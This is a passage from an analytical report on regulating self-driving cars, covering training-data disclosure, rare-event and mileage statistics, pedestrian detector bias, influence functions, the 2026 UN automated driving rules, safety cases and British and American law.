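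The US Food and Drug Administration asks for similar evidence about medical AI. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, who labelled it, how well it represents the intended patients, and how they kept the test data separate from the training data. It also recommends that they report performance separately by characteristics such as age, sex and race. The recommendations aren't binding, but a manufacturer that ignores them risks delaying its product's approval, which is a stronger incentive than an undefined duty to post a summary.

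Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a public version of such records in 2018, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Every dataset would come with answers to standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling and suitable uses, much as electronic components come with data sheets. A driving company could publish a datasheet without releasing any footage.

### Rare events and the size of a dataset

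A total such as 80,000 hours sounds large, but it may contain no examples of an event that a fleet meets every week. Suppose an event happens on average r times per hour of driving, and a dataset contains T hours. If the events are independent of one another:

expected number of examples = r × T

chance of no examples = e^(−r × T)

The table applies this to NVIDIA's public dataset, the data for Alpamayo 1, and the roughly 115,000 hours of data for the newer Alpamayo 2 Super. Each cell gives the expected number of examples, then the chance that the dataset contains none.

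| How often the event happens | 1,700 hours | 80,000 hours | 115,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1.7 (18%) | 80 (almost 0%) | 115 (almost 0%) |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 0.17 (84%) | 8 (0.03%) | 11.5 (0.001%) |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 0.017 (98%) | 0.8 (45%) | 1.15 (32%) |
| Once in 1 million hours | 0.0017 (99.8%) | 0.08 (92%) | 0.115 (89%) |

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week, or 100,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph. A fleet of that size would encounter a once-in-100,000-hours event about once a week, yet there is a 45% chance that 80,000 hours of training data would not include one. A developer would need about 300,000 hours of data (r × T ≈ 3) for a 95% chance of at least one example.

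The mix of driving conditions in a dataset matters as much as the total hours. For example, an event might happen once in 10,000 hours of night driving and never by day. If 20% of an 80,000-hour dataset was recorded at night, the developer can expect 1.6 examples of the event, with a 20% chance of none. If only 2% was recorded at night, the developer can expect 0.16 examples, with an 85% chance of none. The developer would give the same answer on the European form for either dataset.

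These figures are a starting point for questions, not a prediction of crashes. Developers search their fleets' recordings for rare scenes and simulate others, so they may have many more examples than they would get by chance. A network can also handle a new scene because it resembles familiar ones. But one example is rarely enough to learn from, and real events cluster, so eight examples from the same street on the same evening are much less useful than eight from different cities.

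### Children and darker-skinned pedestrians

Counts by group can reveal faults that an average hides. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study first released in 2023, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. They added the labels for age (20,115 of them), gender and skin tone themselves. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and showed significant gender bias at night.

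The evidence on skin tone is more mixed. The study's first version reported a gap of about 7.5 points between lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians, but the revised version no longer gives this as a main finding. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, 2019) also found that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians, and that neither time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the difference. Both studies tested research models on camera images. Robotaxis that also use lidar, which measures shape and distance, may have a smaller gap or none, but the public cannot check because operators do not publish miss rates by group.

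An overall score could hide a gap of this size. If a detector misses 26% of adults and 46% of children, and 5% of the pedestrians in the test are children, its overall miss rate is 0.95 × 26 + 0.05 × 46 = 27%, one point worse than its rate for adults. An assessor would not see the gap unless the developer had labelled the children and reported their results separately.

Knowing what is in the training data does not establish why a detector misses children more often than adults, however. Children might be rare in the data, or they might be harder to detect because they are small and often hidden behind parked cars. A developer can test this by adding more examples of children to the training data, retraining, and measuring the miss rate again at the same height and distance. If the gap remains, the developer needs a better camera or detector, or the car has to drive more slowly where children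 are likely to be.

### From a dataset to one decision

A list of sources cannot explain one decision, because the list is the same for every decision the model makes. Alpamayo's 80,000 hours of recordings contributed to both its right and its wrong plans. To link one plan to its training data, an investigator would have to know which examples led the model to that plan.

The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the network and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

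influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z with respect to the network's weights, and ∇L(test) is the same gradient for the decision under investigation. H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient of the overall training loss changes as the weights change. A negative result means that giving z more weight in training would have reduced the error on this decision.

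A toy planner learns a single number, the distance at which to start braking for a pedestrian. Its training data come from four drivers, who braked at 20, 22, 24 and 34 metres, and the learned distance is their average, 25. In a new scene the right distance is 30. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 25 − 30 = −5 for the new scene and 25 − 34 = −9 for the fourth driver, and H is 1. The fourth driver's influence is therefore −(−5) × 1 × (−9) = −45.

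Removing one of four examples takes away a quarter of the weight, so the formula predicts the loss will rise by 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25. Retraining on the other three drivers gives 22 metres, and the loss rises from 12.5 to 32, an increase of 19.5. The formula correctly shows that the fourth driver is helpful but underestimates how much, because it is an approximation for small changes and removing a quarter of the data is a large one.

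With a real network, the main obstacle is the size of H. Alpamayo 1 has about 10.5 billion weights, so H would have 10.5 billion squared entries, or roughly 10²⁰. That is too many to store, so researchers have to approximate H. They also need a gradient for every training example they want to score. At one example per second of driving, 80,000 hours would require 288 million gradients.

The approximations have a poor record on large networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, published in 2021 by Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights and found plausible patterns, but at that size nobody could check the scores by retraining repeatedly. *Do Influence Functions Work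 on Large Language Models?*, published in 2024 by Zhe Li and colleagues, found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings tested.

A newer method, described in *MAGIC* (2025) by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, traces the effect of each example through the whole training process instead of approximating it from the finished network. Its predictions of what would happen if some of the data were removed came close to the actual results, while those of earlier methods often correlated only weakly with them. But the calculation has to work back through the entire training run for each output it explains. A company that had kept the data, their order and every training setting might do that for one fatal crash, but it could not do it for every hard stop.

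Even perfect influence scores would not directly identify missing training data, a common cause of failure, because only examples in the dataset can have a score. A model trained without examples of people crossing away from a crosswalk could fail as Uber's software did in Tempe. Its influence scores might identify hundreds of examples of cyclists riding along the road, and an engineer would have to infer from them what was missing.

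Searching for similar scenes takes less work and is probably more useful after most crashes. The company would count the training clips that resemble the crash, add more of them, retrain the model, and replay the crash. If the new model brakes in time and a model retrained with the same number of ordinary clips added instead does not, that is good evidence that missing data contributed to the crash.

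### Privacy, copyright and trade secrets

Publishing a driving dataset would expose the people in it, because street recordings show faces, number plates and who was outside a clinic and when. Publishing counts is much less risky, since a table of pedestrians by age band and time of day identifies nobody if the groups are large.

Privacy rules can also make it harder to find unfair errors. To measure whether a detector misses darker-skinned people, someone has to label people's skin tone. NVIDIA's licence for its public dataset prohibits re-identification and biometric inference. This protects the people filmed, but a researcher might reasonably worry that labelling their age or skin tone would breach the licence. The licence also limits use to developing driving systems with NVIDIA technology and expires after 12 months, so an independent auditor might need separate permission.

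Copyright matters less for driving footage than for chatbot training data, because carmakers usually record the footage themselves. It matters more for general-purpose models that developers build driving models on, such as Cosmos-Reason. A complete list of such a model's sources might help a photographer claim payment, but a safety engineer could learn very little about the car from it.

Trade secrecy is the strongest objection to detailed public disclosure. Recordings of rare events are expensive to collect, and a breakdown by city could reveal where a company plans to launch next. But a regulator could receive the full counts in confidence, choose 50 kinds of scene, and watch the company search its data for each. The company could publish the counts as broad ranges for the conditions that matter most to the public, such as night driving, rain, children, and people crossing away from a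 crosswalk. It could also publish how often the system fails in each condition.

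## The UN driving regulation of 2026: approval without explaining the network

The first worldwide rules for driverless cars require developers to give evidence that a car drives safely, but not to explain how its network reaches a decision. WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts with the same technical requirements. They cover any system that does all the driving under stated conditions, even if a person must stay ready to take over.

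### Two texts and whom they bind

UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where carmakers need official approval before selling a new type of vehicle, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such regulations are binding on the countries that apply them, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a different group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China. It has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law.

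Twelve members, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, voted for the template, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. After the vote, members are expected to start incorporating all or part of the template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that a country that cannot do so must give WP.29 its reasons in writing. China told the forum's working party that its national rules would follow the draft but add more detailed provisions.

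Regulation 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. Until it takes effect, carmakers seeking European approval for a fully automated vehicle have to use an EU regulation from 2022.

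### What a developer has to show

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk. The rules don't define this standard numerically. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison and doesn't favour any method. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adoption but complained that nobody can currently measure this standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

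An auditor examines the company's safety management, which means how it finds risks, assigns responsibility for them and checks its suppliers, from design until the last car is taken out of service. Bad procedures can make a car dangerous, though the Alliance rightly objects that good ones do not guarantee a safe car. Before the Tempe crash, an auditor could have noticed that Uber's testing unit had no formal safety plan.

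The developer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also show that its simulations are credible, since a simulated car that brakes better than the real one could pass tests the real one would fail. These requirements also cover the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation tools, which the Alliance considers excessive.

An independent reviewer checks the safety case, although the Alliance points out that the draft didn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The authority then assesses the safety case and may run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let the assessor choose test scenes inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the developer designed the system for. But these tests are optional for each country, which is a pity because a developer's own tests are least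 likely to cover the situations it has overlooked.

The manufacturer must keep monitoring the car after it goes on sale. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the permitted conditions among the events to report. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days in some cases, and submit safety data every year. The Alliance argues that the injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Missed incidents may be a bigger problem. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, the authority might not hear about it promptly.

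The rules also leave out remote assistance, which the drafting group listed among the topics that the original texts do not address. Remote assistance was part of what went wrong in Austin in January 2026, when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

### Fourteen seconds of images

Every car must carry a data recorder that keeps visual images from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a collision, to seven seconds after it. The drafters filled in this requirement only in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The recorder also logs time-stamped flags for collisions, severe system failures, requests for a person to take over and unexpected handovers, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* by TRL, a British transport research company. These flags can show whether the system or a person was driving, which often decides who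 is liable.

Seven seconds of images would have shown investigators the Tempe crash from the moment Uber's sensors first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. But neither the images nor the flags that TRL describes would have shown how the software's labels for her changed, so the NTSB would still have depended on Uber's own logs.

The recording can also end too early or never start. If a car stopped after a collision and moved off ten seconds later, the images would already have ended, unless the movement triggered a new recording. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian and the car narrowly misses her, nothing may trigger a recording.

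### What the rules say about AI

According to its preamble, the draft template was "developed on the principal of being performance based and technology neutral". A modular system and an end-to-end model therefore face the same requirements. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, likewise describes a framework built on the safety case with no single performance metric. A developer may use a network that nobody can interpret as long as the evidence about its driving is good enough.

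The only firm position on AI that Sandhu and colleagues identify is the framework's assumption that a car's software will not keep learning on the road in ways that change how it drives. If it did, the system in use would no longer be the one the authority approved. A background paper for the UN's AI working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version, which the developer has to validate again and release as a controlled update.

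In December 2025, OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, submitted a paper to clarify a statement on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists the paper alongside the draft. In publicly supporting the final rules, the two groups emphasised flexibility for innovation, which a duty to make networks explainable would have reduced.

The main requirements that Sandhu and colleagues list do not include disclosing training data or explaining the network's decisions. The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law, so a European duty to do either would probably have to come through rules like these. The closest the UN drafters have come is a proposal for the guidance document, submitted by the engineering body SAE. It would require the manufacturer to find and explain the root cause of any crash during its own road tests or the authority's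 confirmatory tests. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the cause before getting approval. A company could explain such a failure with replays and altered versions of the scene, even if the network itself remained unreadable.

The guidance may not be final before March 2027. The separate AI working group began in 2025 with a proposal from Britain and Germany. The proposal warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). The group's April 2026 draft covers end-to-end systems and sets out risks in specification, design and training, data management, testing, and monitoring in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The group has also planned a passage on data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact". The document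 is meant as a reference and will not set requirements. In March 2026 Sweden's representative was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess AI.

### A small safety case for pedestrians at night

A safety case might start with the claim that a car yields to pedestrians at night on lit city streets, at speeds up to 30 mph. It divides that claim into smaller ones, gives an argument for each, and supports each argument with evidence.

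Some of the argument is simple physics, as an example with invented figures shows. At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4² ÷ 12, or about 22 metres, to stop. If the developer can show that the car detects pedestrians at 40 metres, it can stop with about 18 metres to spare.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Would explaining the network help? |
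|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects pedestrians at 40 metres | It needs only 22 metres to stop | Miss rates on the track and road, by age, clothing and lighting | Hardly, because the miss rate already answers the question |
| It stops wherever people cross | Its braking does not depend on crosswalk stripes | 3,000 scenes run with and without stripes, and no failures | Yes, by suggesting which features to remove |
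| The tests cover the nights it will meet | The developer has compared its tests with real traffic | Counts of rain, glare, dark clothing and mid-block crossings | Sometimes, by revealing a condition nobody had listed |
| The latest update has not made it worse | The new release passes everything the old one passed | Results for each release on the same scenes | Yes, if it shows which parts changed |
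| The company will notice failures on the road | It reviews near misses as well as crashes | Samples of ordinary driving checked by people | Yes, when engineers look for the cause |

Written reasons and heat maps would add very little to this case, since neither necessarily reflects what made the car brake. The 3,000 paired scenes are much better evidence, because the car still stopped when the stripes were removed.

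An explanation would make the case much stronger if it let the assessor draw conclusions about untested scenes. Suppose a modular planner brakes for any object whose predicted path crosses the car's, whatever its label, and keeps the object's past positions when the label changes. An assessor who has checked that rule can be fairly confident that a label change will not erase a pedestrian's history, even for untested combinations of labels. She still needs evidence that the perception system detects the object. An end-to-end model has no such rule to check, so the developer has to compensate with more tests, a wider range of scenes, or a separate rule-based checker.

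Draft guidance on coverage recognises part of this difficulty. It suggests judging a set of tests by the environments, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules it covers, and notes that none of these is enough alone. For example, a developer could test a vehicle on every road in a city without testing how it responds to a person pushing a bicycle.

### How many miles without a death

A fleet might be able to show that its network is safe, without anyone explaining how the network works, by driving far enough on public roads without killing anyone. The difficulty is the distance this would require.

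The formula for rare events in a dataset also applies here. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls below 5% when rn reaches about 3. This gives the rule of three:

upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence = 3 ÷ miles driven without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate was no higher. At two million miles a week, which Waymo's fleet was driving in the autumn of 2025, that would take more than two and a half years.

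The rule works only if nobody dies. After one death the 3 becomes about 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025. By then at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and was then run over by another driver. It would be unreasonable to blame the software for the first death, and there is little sign that it caused the second. But the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths that careful drivers could not have prevented, so leaving such deaths out of Waymo's count would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

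So Waymo's mileage to that date could not establish whether its death rate was above or below the human one. Even at a steady two million miles a week, Waymo would have reached about 250 million miles by the end of November 2026, and with two deaths it would need more than twice that to establish a lower rate.

### What the robotaxi studies have found

Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can learn from them much sooner. Two studies earlier than the 2026 one by IIHS, the insurers' institute, also compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human drivers. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles.

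| Study | Driving covered | What it counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Four US cities | Crashes that people would typically report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million miles, to January 2025 | Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million miles | Claims for injuries to other people | 92% fewer |

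These percentages measure different things, so the gap between 68% and 92% doesn't mean the studies disagree. Liability claims mostly leave out crashes that were somebody else's fault, which favours a car that other drivers often hit from behind. The serious-injury result rests on a handful of Waymo crashes, and the insurance result rests on two injury claims, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have had. The IIHS figure is the least favourable to Waymo, but it is probably the most useful because it comes from outside the company and covers a common type of crash.

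Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often where they operate than human drivers do. They are better evidence of safety than any explanation of the network could be. But they cover only one company's cars, which use lidar, detailed maps and remote staff, so they provide almost no evidence about a camera-only car from another developer.

### What an average hides

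A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still have a serious fault. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school-bus fault when it filed the recall, so the fault did not show up in the crash rate. It would have shown up only after a car injured someone, such as a child stepping out from in front of the bus.

The claim about pedestrians at night has the same problem. American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, roughly three quarters of them in the dark. If Americans drive a quarter of their 3.2 trillion annual miles at night, the rate is about 0.66 deaths per 100 million night miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 450 million miles at night without killing a pedestrian to show it was no worse than American drivers. A fleet driving two million miles a week, a quarter of them at night, would need more than 17 years to cover that distance.

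No software version lasts nearly that long. Suppose a company releases a major update every six weeks, and its fleet drives 12 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, the record for that release alone shows only that its death rate is probably below 3 ÷ 12 million, or 25 per 100 million miles, a limit about 23 times the human rate. Companies reasonably reply that most of the software stays the same between releases, so earlier miles are still some evidence of safety. This argument is easier to defend for a modular system in which engineers changed one part than for an end-to-end model, where retraining can change every weight.

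A network that learns something new can get worse at something it used to do well. Canada has asked the UN's AI working group to add this risk to its draft, under the names "regression" and "catastrophic forgetting", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Suppose an update reduces ordinary collisions from 100 a year to 80 but raises collisions with pedestrians at night from one to four. The total falls from 101 to 84, so the company could truthfully announce 17% fewer collisions even though its cars hit more pedestrians at night.

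A regulator can guard against this by asking for results by release and type of scene, and by keeping a set of test scenes that the developer could not have trained on. Every release would have to pass on these scenes before it reached the fleet.

### Testing on the public

The EU has approved automated driving systems in a similar way since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set out the procedures for fully automated vehicles. These originally covered only small production runs, but an amendment in 2026 began to lift that limit for cars that park themselves, according to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026).

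*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, November 2026) makes the most direct criticism of this regulation. It builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning produces calculations that do not match human reasoning. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when a car meets other road users in an open environment, so nobody could find it by reading the code, even with full access and unlimited expertise.

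According to Eriksson, European regulators responded by restricting where the cars may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system rather than its parts, and monitoring the cars after approval. This monitoring removes the boundary between testing a product and selling it. He concludes that the regulation does not resolve the uncertainty before a car goes on sale, and that the public have become subjects in an experiment with no end date.

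The UN rules have all three features, so his criticism fairly describes them too. Unlike passengers, pedestrians never agreed to take part, and the monitoring exists because the authority expects to learn things it did not know when it approved the car. Supporters of the UN rules accept some of this. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

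It is harder to say whether the experiment is wrong, because keeping the cars off the road until nobody has doubts would leave more driving to people, who crash more often than Waymo's cars. New human drivers also learn on public roads among pedestrians who did not consent. But a learner has an instructor and endangers one street at a time, while a faulty update can reach thousands of cars within days. That difference seems to justify releasing updates to a few cars first rather than banning the cars.

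Authorities may also be unable to judge the evidence. Britain and Germany were worried about authorities' ability to audit AI development, and the Alliance goes further and says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the template calls for. The Alliance has an interest in making this argument because it opposes government review before sale, but the two governments have no such interest. An authority that can't judge a safety case may check only that it has all its chapters.

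### Testing behaviour when nobody can read the mechanism

Defenders of the UN approach can reply that authorities can test what a system does without understanding how it works, just as a driving examiner can pass people without knowing how their brains work. If a car stops for pedestrians in thousands of varied scenes that its developer did not choose, that is a better reason to approve it than a persuasive explanation of its network, which might not reflect how the network actually works.

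This reply is right about what should count most, but a 40-minute driving test is enough for a person only because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. Someone who stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk will almost certainly stop for one in the middle of the block, so she need not test both. A network might have learned to stop for the crosswalk's stripes rather than the pedestrian. Examiners of networks therefore need many more tests, including odd ones that would be a waste of time with a person, and some idea of which odd ones to try.

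Explanations can help an authority choose which scenes to test. It could ask the developer for its internal list of known shortcuts and past failures, along with any heat maps or readable labels that its engineers use, and build confirmatory tests from them. It would not have to believe the explanations, since each test would show whether a suspected weakness was real. The UN rules allow an authority to consider the system's description and safety concept when it selects scenes, so this would not need a new regulation.

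According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has proposed at least two further rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. The group already lists the safety case requirements among the provisions to improve.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is almost the same as the standard in the UN rules. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat who was entitled to let the system drive is generally immune from prosecution for how it drove.

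The Act's rules on candour are stronger than the UN's. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Under such a law, Cruise's silence about the dragging in San Francisco could have been an offence specific to automated driving, whereas American prosecutors had to rely on a general law against false records. Britain plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so no one knows yet how strictly it will enforce these duties.

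The United States has no equivalent approval because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force. NHTSA instead collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls, while states decide whether the cars may operate on their roads. Federal standards must be objective and measurable, and the Alliance argues that a safety case cannot meet that requirement. It suggests that NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate regulation and audit them after the cars are on sale.

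So American regulators rely even more than European ones on what happens on the road. This lets companies deploy safer cars sooner, and it let Waymo build up most of the mileage in these studies. But NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem only from a media report. Under the UN rules, an authority that thought to ask could have found out how the car behaves around a stopped school bus before approving it, and could have asked again after the August update.
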